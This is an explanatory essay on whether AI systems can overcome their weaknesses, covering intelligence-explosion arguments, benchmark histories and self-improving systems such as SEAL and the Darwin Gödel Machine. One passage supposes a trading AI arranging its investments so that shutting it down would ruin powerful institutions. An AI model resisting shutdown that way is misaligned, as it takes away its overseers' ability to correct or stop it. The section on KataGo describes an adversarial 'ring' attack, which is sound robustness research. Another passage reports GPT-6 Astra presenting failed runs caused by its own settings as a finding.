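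Both cases assume that the machine can eventually get to 1. If its design limited it to 0.6, we would replace (1 − *w*) with (0.6 − *w*), and no amount of research skill would get it to 0.9 without a change of design. We can't learn from the model whether real machines have such limits, or which of their weaknesses belong to case B.

### Is there a single thing to amplify?

The 2018 essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in different senses at different steps of his argument. When he infers that a superintelligence would be better than us at building AI, he means the whole range of human cognitive abilities, including building AI, but when he derives exponential growth, he means a single quantity.

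According to the essay, neither sense works for the whole argument. If intelligence is a wide range of abilities, there may be no single number for Bostrom's equation, and a machine might have to improve many separate skills, in the right balance, to get better at building AI. If intelligence is a single quantity like IQ, a machine could have plenty of it and still be useless at building AI.

A commenter replied that an AI could make progress on several abilities at once, and that a few features of the mind may account for nearly all of our reasoning ability. The philosopher David Chalmers gives a more careful answer in *The Singularity* (2010). He mainly argues that people will build a machine more intelligent than any person. Because that machine will be better than people at designing machines, it will design a more intelligent one, and so on. He acknowledges that this assumes we can compare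 the intelligence of different systems, but he also offers a version without that assumption. It requires only a capacity that helps its owner create systems with more of it, and that correlates with the abilities we care about.

Chalmers's argument needs a machine's skill at AI research to lead to improvements in its other abilities. The strong correlations between AI models' benchmark scores don't show this, because human developers made those models.

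The objection is a bigger problem for Bostrom's exponential curve than for the repair claim. Case A involves only one skill that can improve another, not general intelligence. But if building AI requires many abilities in the right balance, a machine's weaknesses are more likely to hinder its attempts to repair them, as in case B.

### What if each gain is harder than the last?

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compares self-improvement to a nuclear reaction. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Physicists use *k* for the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next round. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. The first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of only 1.0006, but its neutron level doubled every two minutes. For a machine, *k* would be how much further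 improvement each unit of improvement makes possible.

Yudkowsky sets out the argument that *k* could be below 1, an outcome he calls an intelligence fizzle. For many problems in computer science, steady gains in performance take exponentially more computing power. A machine that put 1,000 units of work into improving itself might gain only the natural log of 1,000, or about 6.908 units. If it put those units back in too, the total gain would rise to about 6.915, and further rounds would add almost nothing.

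Yudkowsky's case for an intelligence explosion starts with human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains don't seem to have become exponentially harder to produce. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, but a machine could use its discoveries to expand or speed up its own hardware. Yudkowsky admits that his summary of human evolution is "incredibly oversimplified". It is also evidence about natural selection, which can improve a brain without understanding it.

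Science offers some evidence of diminishing returns. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one participant used four lists of significant advances to estimate that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. But people who compile such lists may choose a similar number of advances from each period regardless of how many there were, which alone would make the number per scientist fall as the number of scientists grew. Another participant, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said that the first experiments were fairly simple and won a Nobel Prize, but that each of their own had to be much harder than the one before.

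A machine trying to catch up with people is in an easier position than a scientist at the frontier. Nobody knows whether the next problem in physics has a solution we can find, but if a machine is bad at something most people do well, we know that at least one kind of mind can do it. Easy improvements are also more likely to remain. Case A already includes diminishing returns, which slow the repair but don't prevent it. The first half of the rise from 0.2 to 0.9 takes 1.2 years, and the second half takes 3.0.

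*k* does not have to be above 1 either. If each unit of improvement makes another half unit possible, a gain of 1 leads to 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, for a total of 2. The gains shrink toward zero, but they still double the improvement the programmers put in, which might be enough to cure a weakness.

### Waiting for experiments

According to *Superintelligence 6*, the writer Kevin Kelly argues that faster thought would not speed up progress very much, because slower parts of research would soon hold it back. The limit works like Amdahl's law. If a robotics project takes 10 days of thought and 90 days of testing in real kitchens, even infinitely fast thought would make it only 1.1 times as fast.

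The notes also give an example of how weak feedback can be at first. If Google's staff spend about 0.5% of their working time on searches, making the company's search engine 10% faster would save them only 0.05% of their time, so Google would make its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. A company or machine speeds itself up noticeably only when it improves something that takes up a large part of its own work.

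More effort doesn't always bring faster progress either. The notes compare OECD funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply in the early 1980s, with several measures of how the technologies improved. Funding and improvement were surprisingly weakly related, and some of the measures followed almost straight lines. This is only one example, and money is an imperfect measure of skilled effort, but it suggests we shouldn't assume that increases in optimisation power smoothly produce better results.

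A better researcher may need fewer experiments. People learn to fold a shirt without a million attempts, so it must be possible to learn much more from each attempt than current robots do. A machine could also run many tests in parallel or train in simulation, as Figure's balance controller did. These methods work less well when each experiment depends on the result of the last, or when nobody can simulate the task accurately.

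Another reply is that slow experiments could turn an explosion into decades of gradual improvement without stopping it, much as delayed neutrons slowed the Chicago reactor. Its reaction took two minutes to double because about 0.6% of its neutrons emerged only after a delay, and without those neutrons it would have died out. Yudkowsky notes that a reactor that reached the same *k* without relying on delayed neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. The size of *k* determines whether the reaction grows, while the delay affects how fast. Slow experiments are therefore a serious objection to Bostrom's view that a machine would probably go from human level to superintelligence within years or less, but a much weaker objection to his claim that machines could *eventually* overcome their early weaknesses, unless the necessary experiments are impossible.

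### Could one strength be enough?

In case A, the machine has its full research skill from the first day, but its weak ability takes more than four years to reach 0.9. It could do a great deal of research in that time. A machine can have a large effect on the world before it is good at everything, so the date when it matches people at every task may not be the most important one.

Bostrom imagines an AI that can design molecular machines but has no other skills. If its designs led to a much better way of making things, it could transform industry even if it couldn't hold a conversation. But he adds that, to be useful, such an AI might have to understand vague requests, deal with unexpected faults and obtain materials, which together require a wide range of abilities.

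People could supply many of the abilities an AI lacks. A participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion worried about an AI that only traded shares, but did it so well that it gathered a significant proportion of the world's wealth. It wouldn't need charm or legal knowledge, because its owners could hire people who had them. Another participant replied that people would close the stock markets before letting one trader become so dominant. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* imagined a trading AI that arranged its investments so that shutting it down would ruin many kinds of powerful institutions. But this takes some understanding of how those institutions would react, so the AI would need either a second strength or a designer who had planned the arrangement in advance.

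Some strengths bring very little power. Bostrom argues that a slightly wider range of mental abilities gave humans their dominant position on Earth. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, replies that a much larger increase in brain size and complexity before humans appeared had no such effect. A supercomputer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but no control over what the mouse does.

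One comment in the same discussion suggests that the decisive human advantage may have been a specific improvement in storing and communicating information, rather than general intelligence. If that is right, this one strength let people take over most of the planet while they remained very bad at arithmetic.

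## Which weaknesses of AI systems have closed, how fast, and by what means?

Developers have made most of the fixes to AI systems so far, mainly by training larger models on more data, letting models reason for longer before they answer, training them on more examples of whatever they do badly, or giving them tools. Developers usually change several of these at once and publish few details, so it is often hard to tell which change worked. A higher score may also mean only that a model has got better at that particular test. A good check is to alter the questions and see whether the model can still answer them.

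### From school sums to open problems

In 2022 PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion weights, solved 18% of the word problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of primary-school mathematics. Its prompt included a few example problems with their answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues added written working to those examples. PaLM then wrote out its own working too, and solved 57%. Its weights had not changed, so the improvement came from longer reasoning.

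OpenAI reported a score of 92% for GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 was a stronger model in general and wrote out its working, but OpenAI had also put some of the benchmark's practice problems into the model's training data. We can't tell how much each of these three factors helped.

Researchers then needed harder tests. Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. Its problems can take a specialist hours or days, and the leading models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. Epoch later added an even harder set, Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 98% on Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

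A model might do well on any of these tests because its training included something similar, but an open problem has no known answer to remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that in any network you can't split in two by cutting a single link, you can choose a set of loops that together use every link exactly twice. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

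In less than five years, language models went from failing most school word problems to proving one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, and the skill carries over to new questions. Much of the improvement after 2023 probably came from reinforcement learning, since software can check many mathematical answers.

### Irrelevant details

Suppose Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, though five of Sunday's are small. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. In 2024 several language models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

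Researchers at Apple added a remark like this to each problem in a set from the GSM8K benchmark. Mitchell reports in The Yale Review that every model they tested did substantially worse on the altered problems. A high score on the original benchmark had therefore overstated how well the models could do school mathematics. Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who argued in autumn 2025 that there was no easy fix because models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

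By late 2026, mistakes like the one about the kiwis no longer seemed typical. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the unevenness of the newest models is no longer a matter of simple errors. Longer reasoning is the most likely explanation, because a model that rechecks the question has a chance to count the small kiwis with the rest. The models in the Apple study were from 2024, but a year later *Recitation over Reasoning* found that small changes to a problem could still badly mislead a reasoning model.

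Models also still score lower on altered tests in other subjects. The GDPval benchmark gives models realistic work tasks from 44 occupations. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, has added tasks to it, and every model on Mercor's leaderboard scores lower on the extended version.

| Model | Original GDPval | Extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
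| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |

The lower scores alone don't prove much, because the extra tasks may just be harder. It's more interesting that Fable 5 has the lowest score of the five on the original benchmark and the highest on the extended one. This may be because the other four had trained on tasks closer to the original benchmark, which anyone can download.

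### Humanity's Last Exam

By 2024 the best models were getting close to full marks on many exam-style benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI responded with Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions written by experts in many disciplines. The paper that introduced it, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, January 2025), reported a best score of 8% on the full set. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools.

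The first score was low partly because of how the makers chose the questions. They tried each question on the leading models of the time and rejected any the models could answer. Suppose a model can answer 700 out of 1,000 expert questions, and the makers keep the other 300. That model will score close to zero even though it knows most of the material. Another model that knows no more overall will score higher, because it gets different questions wrong. So some of the early improvement would have happened even if newer models had known no more than earlier ones.

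That can't account for a rise to 74.2%. Scale and longer reasoning must have contributed, but so did tools, which the models in the original paper did not have. A model that can search the web doesn't need to remember an obscure fact about hummingbird anatomy. In the previous section's terms, search partly compensates for the weakness instead of repairing it.

The makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, reported in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it. So the high scores don't depend on questions the makers later dropped, though a new exam on the same subjects would be a stricter check.

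### Puzzles designed to be new

The AI researcher François Chollet devised the ARC puzzles in 2019 to test whether a machine can work out a rule it has never seen. They use pairs of coloured grids, like the ConceptARC puzzles described earlier, and knowing a lot of facts helps little. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported in December 2024 that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on the first series, now called ARC-AGI-1.

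Most of that ability did not carry over to ARC-AGI-2, a harder series released in March 2025. Its puzzles are of the same kind but combine several rules. The version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public scored about 53% on the old series and under 3% on the new one.

ARC-AGI-2 then remained difficult for AI systems for less than two years. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in an annual competition, whose entries must run without internet access, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, was one of four entrants to pass 85%.

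Percentage points make it hard to compare the speed of this repair with that of others, because the last few points on a test are usually the hardest to gain. The odds of success, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones, are a fairer measure. On ARC-AGI-2 the odds rose about 33-fold in a year, from 0.32 to 10.4. On Humanity's Last Exam they also rose about 33-fold, from 0.087 to 2.9, but over 22 months.

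One top-ranked entry shows how such a repair can work. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, started from an open language model with 176 billion weights and compressed it to run on four modest graphics chips. Each puzzle comes with solved examples, which are pairs of grids. Several agents separately write programs that turn the first grid of each pair into the second, and they can test these programs on the examples before applying them to the new grid. Another agent inspects and revises the solutions. This system scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard. One of the selected entries also used reinforcement learning, but Frieder concludes that no single component produced the result.

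The model didn't have to be large either. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That is higher than the 2025 winner's score, though the winner was scored on a different, private set of puzzles.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small two-dimensional games. Players aren't told the rules or the goal, so they have to experiment. People can solve all the games, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly that OpenAI's researchers were puzzled, given its ability in mathematics.

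In July 2026 OpenAI reported that two settings had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The first kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, which the official test setup discarded. The second condensed the record of a long game so that it fitted into the model's input. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new settings.

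GPT-6 Astra followed five weeks later. The foundation tested it in its standard setup, where a model can carry forward only the notes it writes, and in one that preserves its reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports these scores at four settings for how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
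| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helped the model a great deal when it kept only its notes, but could add almost nothing when its earlier reasoning was preserved. So in the standard setup, the model was probably held back mainly by having to work out the rules again, rather than by an inability to work them out. The cost of the tests fits this explanation. With notes only, the tests cost about $26,000 at maximum effort and about $48,000 at medium effort, because a model that thought harder about each move needed far fewer moves.

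Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the near-perfect score to the software around the model. That software explains the difference between the two columns, but the models improved too. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% was the highest score any model had achieved in the standard setup, and newer models have since done better there. Faisal gives 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

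It is debatable which setup is fairer. ARC Prize compares models with people, who can remember what they were thinking a minute ago when they play these games. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. On the other hand, whatever a model works out in one game is lost when the game ends. Frieder's agents save confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files for use later in the same game, but their weights don't change.

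The foundation tests models on games it keeps mostly private, so we can tell that the skill carries over to new games of this kind. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 early in 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Judging by the move from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, scores on the earlier series will be a poor guide to how well models do on it.

### Seeing what is in a picture

Models have been slower to catch up on visual tasks. In *Vision language models are blind* (2024), Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues asked four leading models questions such as whether two circles overlap and how many times two lines cross. The models averaged about 58% on these questions, which hardly anyone with normal eyesight would get wrong. A year later, *A Definition of AGI* found that visual processing was still one of GPT-5's weak points. At the end of 2025, *The Shape of AI*, a post in Mollick's newsletter One Useful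 Thing, still listed simple visual puzzles among the things AI did badly, and described models as not yet good enough at reading medical images to replace doctors.

The ARC-AGI-2 puzzle files store each grid as rows of numbers, so a program can solve the puzzles without a picture. High scores are therefore not evidence that AI systems have become better at interpreting images.

Using a computer is a more practical test, since it usually requires finding the right button on a screen. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra completes tasks on the web benchmark Mind2Web 1.9 times as fast as users could with GPT-5.6 Sol, although part of this gain came from faster software around the model.

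The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, many of them visual, such as architectural drawings, 3D models and animations. Human judges count a project as automated if the agent's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The best agent managed 2.5% when the benchmark came out in late 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The best agent's odds of success had therefore risen about sevenfold, but it still fell short on about five projects in six.

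Poor vision can't be the only reason, because the projects also include audio and data analysis, and an agent can fail by misunderstanding what the client wants. But it is fair to say this weakness has shrunk much more slowly than the one in mathematics.

### The ring that Go programs miss

KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go far better than any human champion, has a weakness that has survived several direct attempts to fix it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though not by playing Go well in the ordinary sense.

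The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to stop the attacker from capturing the whole group. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned to do this without a computer's help and won convincingly against several superhuman programs. Looking further ahead doesn't fully protect KataGo. The attacker could still beat it when it searched as many as ten million positions before each move.

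KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by adding positions from these attacks to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that an older attacker, after further training against the December 2023 version of KataGo, which had trained on those positions, won 65% of games. From February 2024, KataGo also trained on positions from that attacker. The researchers then retrained the attacker, and it used a larger, oblong ring to beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even though KataGo was searching about 65,000 positions per move.

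The extra training helped somewhat, since 56% is much less than 97%, and it seems to have made successful attacks rarer and harder to find. But KataGo had learned to recognise particular rings, not the general danger of being surrounded, which a human beginner can understand from a single explanation. Changing the architecture didn't solve the problem either, as a Go program the researchers trained using a vision transformer, a very different type of network from KataGo's, was also vulnerable to ring attacks.

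Go programs also had to meet a stricter standard than the other systems in this section. A benchmark measures average performance, while Wang's attacker looks for the worst case and plays it every time. A model that can answer 990,000 out of a million possible questions will score about 99% on a random sample, but an opponent who can find the other 10,000 can reduce its score to zero. KataGo remains superhuman against opponents who play normally. A model that scores 98% on FrontierMath might likewise do much worse if someone trained a program to write problems the model would get wrong.

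People might also do badly against an opponent who had practised thousands of times against an exact copy of them. But a person who lost three games to the same trick would start to watch for it, while KataGo keeps losing until somebody retrains it.

### What do developers fix first?

Mollick thinks AI companies concentrate on whichever weakness is holding their systems back. He calls such a weakness a reverse salient, a term he borrows from the historian Thomas Hughes, who noticed that the development of electrical systems often stalled on a single technical or social problem. Once engineers solved it, the whole system could advance.

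A small weakness can keep an AI system from finishing a large task on its own. One Useful Thing describes how researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 medical reviews in two days. The work would have taken people about 12 working years, and the model was more accurate than the human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email scientists for unpublished data, so a person still had to handle those cases.

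Fixing a weakness can have equally wide effects. Models used to make slides by writing code, which worked but gave dull results. Once Google's image generator could draw legible text, another Google product could produce each slide as a single picture, in almost any style. Mollick also cites mathematics, where models improved quickly once their weakness had become an obvious barrier.

This would help to explain why weaknesses in mathematics and programming closed so fast while KataGo's weakness with rings did not, since no large company's income depends on a Go program. But a reverse salient is easy to identify after somebody has fixed it, and some weaknesses close without anyone targeting them. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic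 difficulty. This game was unlikely to be holding back anyone's products, so general progress is a more plausible cause.

Working on a weakness doesn't guarantee fixing it. At the end of 2025, Mollick listed the lack of lasting memory as a major weakness that many companies were already trying to fix, and thought it might be harder to fix than they expected.

### What remained weak in November 2026?

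In November 2026 Mollick judged Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" an AGI, meaning that it could almost match most experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. From a single request, the model worked out how to control the lights and knob of a small USB keyboard, for which he knew of no public instructions, and wrote six games for it. When he asked for a business that would earn $20,000 a year, it considered 22 ideas and designed a newsletter about local building projects, using public documents from 201 city and county governments. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. He stopped the experiment before the business could take anyone's money, so he didn't find out whether the model could run it.

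The weaknesses appeared when Mollick asked for a website based on a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, a fifteen-week course with tests. Mollick called this version "a brutal slog" and asked for something beautiful, and the model produced a childish game about ringing bells. It also wrote confident explanations of why a poem's rhythm or wording mattered, without taking into account what Auden had said about the poem. The model fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but it hadn't identified any of them itself.

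Mollick isn't sure how much of this is due to the model, because he may not have explained what he wanted, and people's tastes differ. He also ran the tests alone and didn't score the results. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found the tests convincing evidence of how capable AI had become, but had to rely on Mollick's account of the results because he couldn't afford to use the model for more than a few minutes at a time.

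Epoch AI found similar weaknesses in a more systematic test. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six models 11 tasks based on the organisation's work and marked the results as they would mark an employee's. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Models did better at well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. For example, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite seeing many examples of Epoch's graphic style, while a human designer made a clean one.

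GPT-6 Astra also misinterpreted an experiment it ran on other models. It had set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer, and it presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A person might also set the limit too low, but a careful researcher who saw so many runs end without an answer would check the settings before drawing conclusions.

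The test no longer includes one of its original tasks, making a basic chart. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one on the first attempt, so Epoch now partly automates that step. But when Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard for employees.

Judgement and taste are hard for software to score, so it makes sense that they have lagged behind mathematics. Models' failure to notice faults may matter more. In every case Mollick describes, the model was able to fix the problem and failed only to look for it. A model with this weakness needs someone else to tell it what to fix.

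### The histories compared

| Weakness | Early result | Latest result | Main means of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 18% on school word problems (2022) | 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4; proof of the Riemann hypothesis (2026) | Longer reasoning, reinforcement learning, scale |
| Irrelevant details | All models in Apple's study did worse (2024) | Simple errors no longer typical, according to Mollick (2026) | Probably longer reasoning |
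| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 8% (January 2025) | 74.2% with tools (November 2026) | Scale, longer reasoning, tools |
| New grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 24.03% in the annual competition (2025) | 91.25% (2026) | Agents that write and test programs, among other changes |
| Games without instructions (ARC-AGI-3) | No leading model past level one of one game (July 2026) | 81.2% with notes only; 100% with reasoning preserved (late 2026) | Better models, memory within each game |
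| Visual perception | About 58% on very simple questions (2024) | Partly closed; 15.8% of freelance projects, many of them visual (2026) | Unclear |
| Rings in Go | KataGo lost over 97% of games to the attacker (2022) | Still lost 56% (2024) | Targeted training data, with limited success |
| Judgement, taste and noticing faults | 65% of Epoch's requirements (October 2026) | No model met the standard for employees (late 2026) | Feedback from people, one task at a time |

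## Can AI systems now repair their own weaknesses?

People planned and carried out most of the repairs described so far. But an AI system can also change itself by learning something within one conversation, keeping notes for its next task, updating its own weights, rewriting the program that runs it, or doing the research that produces its successor. Each of these changes goes deeper than the one before. Deeper changes can fix more, but they are harder to test and can do more damage if they go wrong.

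### Learning within a conversation

If you show a language model a few messages in an invented code along with their meanings, it can often decode the next one without any change to its weights. The examples are part of its input, and the attention mechanism uses them as the model predicts each new token.

This kind of learning lasts only as long as the conversation, and sometimes it doesn't work at all. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave eight ARC puzzles to a version of Llama with about a billion weights. Each puzzle came with solved examples, but the model solved none of the puzzles. It could solve all eight after brief training on variations of the same examples, with settings chosen by people. The examples contained enough information, but this small model couldn't use it just by reading them.

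### Keeping notes

Scaffolding can save what a model writes and add it to the model's input at the start of a later task. The model is then like a person who can't form new memories but keeps a diary. A note such as "this client wants prices in euros" can permanently stop a mistake the model would otherwise repeat every week.

Notes work badly for skills that are hard to put into words, like scrubbing a pan. They also take up room in the input, so a model with 10,000 clients can't read every note before each task and has to guess which ones matter. A mistaken note keeps misleading the model until somebody deletes it. Notes can also leave a lot out, which is probably why GPT-6 Astra did much better at games that came without instructions when the test preserved its reasoning.

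### A model that writes its own training data

Making a lasting change to what a model can do unaided requires changing its weights. Zweiger and colleagues built SEAL, a system in which the model writes its own training material, which they call a self-edit.

SEAL's main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights. The model could answer questions about a short factual passage while the passage was in its input, but often couldn't without it. The aim was to get the facts into its weights. The model read a passage and listed several things that followed from it. For example, if a passage says that a bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work, one implication is that work began in 1924. SEAL then trained the model on the passage and the list, and tested it on the questions without the passage.

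The updates used a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights *W* alone and adds a small correction:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

*B* and *A* are two thin tables of numbers. If *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million weights. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, together they contain only 64,000 numbers, so each update takes fairly little computation.

SEAL also teaches the model to write better notes, called self-edits, using an outer loop around the inner one, as in the metalearning described earlier. For each of 50 passages, the model wrote five self-edits. SEAL tried each one on a separate copy of the model to see which led to the most correct answers, then trained the model to write more like the best ones. Two rounds were enough. Zweiger and colleagues had first tried more standard reinforcement learning algorithms, but the training was unstable.

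The table shows how many questions the model answered correctly without the passage. For the last column, it learned from 200 passages in a single training run and was then tested on all 974 questions about them.

| What the model trained on | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, before SEAL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
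| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, after SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped. About half of the improvement on single passages came from having the model write notes, and the other half from teaching it to write better ones. After that teaching, its notes were at least as useful to it as those of GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, but it still got more than half of the questions wrong.

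In the second experiment, the billion-weight Llama model chose how to train itself on ARC puzzles. It could rotate or reflect the examples to make more of them, and it could set the learning rate and the length of training. The model had solved nothing from the examples alone. Before it had practised choosing its training, 20% of its self-edits led to a right answer. After practice on 11 other puzzles, 72.5% did. The gain is large, but the test used only eight puzzles, with five self-edits for each, so the figures stand for 8 and 29 successes out of 40. Zweiger and colleagues had also picked puzzles they knew this model could solve with the right training.

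SEAL improves a model's skill at learning, the kind of strength Yudkowsky expected to raise a mind's other abilities. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that makes a system's future version better at a task, including one that gathers new data or rewrites the scaffolding. But SEAL's model could choose only the training data and some settings. People chose the weakness, wrote the update procedure and supplied the questions.

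### Why does new learning damage old learning?

Many of a network's skills depend on the same weights. Training on new material changes those weights to reduce the error on that material, even if the changes harm other skills. As a result, the network often loses earlier skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

A network with only two weights can lose an old answer when it learns a new one. Suppose the network's answer is *ax* + *by*, and both weights are 1. It has correctly learned to answer 2 when *x* and *y* are both 1. You now train it to answer 3 when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0. Because *y* is 0, changing *b* can't affect this answer, so training raises *a* to 3 and leaves *b* at 1. The network gets the new question right, but its answer to the old one is now 4. Training on both questions together would have also lowered *b* to −1, making both answers right.

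One remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones. Developers can do this, but a model that is learning on its own from one user's work may not have the old examples. Another remedy is to allow only changes that preserve the old answers. In the two-weight network, you could raise *a* as long as you lowered *b* by the same amount. But each answer you preserve leaves the network less freedom to learn anything new.

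Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL for forgetting by giving it one passage after another. The model updated itself after each passage and then answered questions about all the earlier ones. Its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell as the updates accumulated, but it never collapsed. The researchers had not included any protection against forgetting, so a method that did might do better.

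Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience without this damage. GPT-6 Astra and Frieder's agents avoided the problem rather than solving it, because their weights didn't change as they played. Similarly, GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and a newer model could score higher by keeping better notes, even if it were no better at learning through its weights.

### An agent that rewrites its own program

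The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. In practice, such proofs are almost never possible. For example, a code-search tool might seem useful to a programming agent but may confuse a model trained with a different tool. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test of whether the change helps.

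They began with a single coding agent, made up of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a simple program that gave it two tools. One tool ran commands. The other could view or overwrite a file, but only the whole file at once. They then ran this procedure for 80 rounds:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the records of its own attempts at a benchmark and proposes a new feature.
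3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it moves on to a larger set, and the most promising agents attempt 200 tasks in all.
5. The system adds the new agent to the archive unless it has lost the ability to edit code.

On SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems in real Python projects, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, about level with the best independently checked, human-designed open-source agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search. On the full benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some drop was likely, because the top score on a small test is usually due partly to luck.

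Many of the changes were simple. One agent gave itself a tool that could replace part of a file instead of the whole file. Others made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

Two comparison runs help explain the improvement. In one, the original agent wrote all the changes, so its descendants' better tools couldn't help with later rounds. That run improved at first but soon slowed down, which suggests that in the full version, earlier improvements helped the agents make later ones. The other run had no archive, and each agent descended from the latest one that still worked, so a single bad change held back every agent after it.

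The archive also gave the system an advantage over natural selection, which can't preserve a harmful change for its possible later use. In the line of agents that led to the best one on SWE-bench, two scored lower than their parents, but the system could still build on them because the archive kept them.

The improvements also carried over, to varying degrees, to models and benchmarks that had played no part in the search.

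| Test | Original agent | Improved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini instead | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, after a search on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, after a search on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The newer Claude model did no better than the older one with the original program, but it did much better with the improved program. So the model's apparent weakness came partly from its tools.

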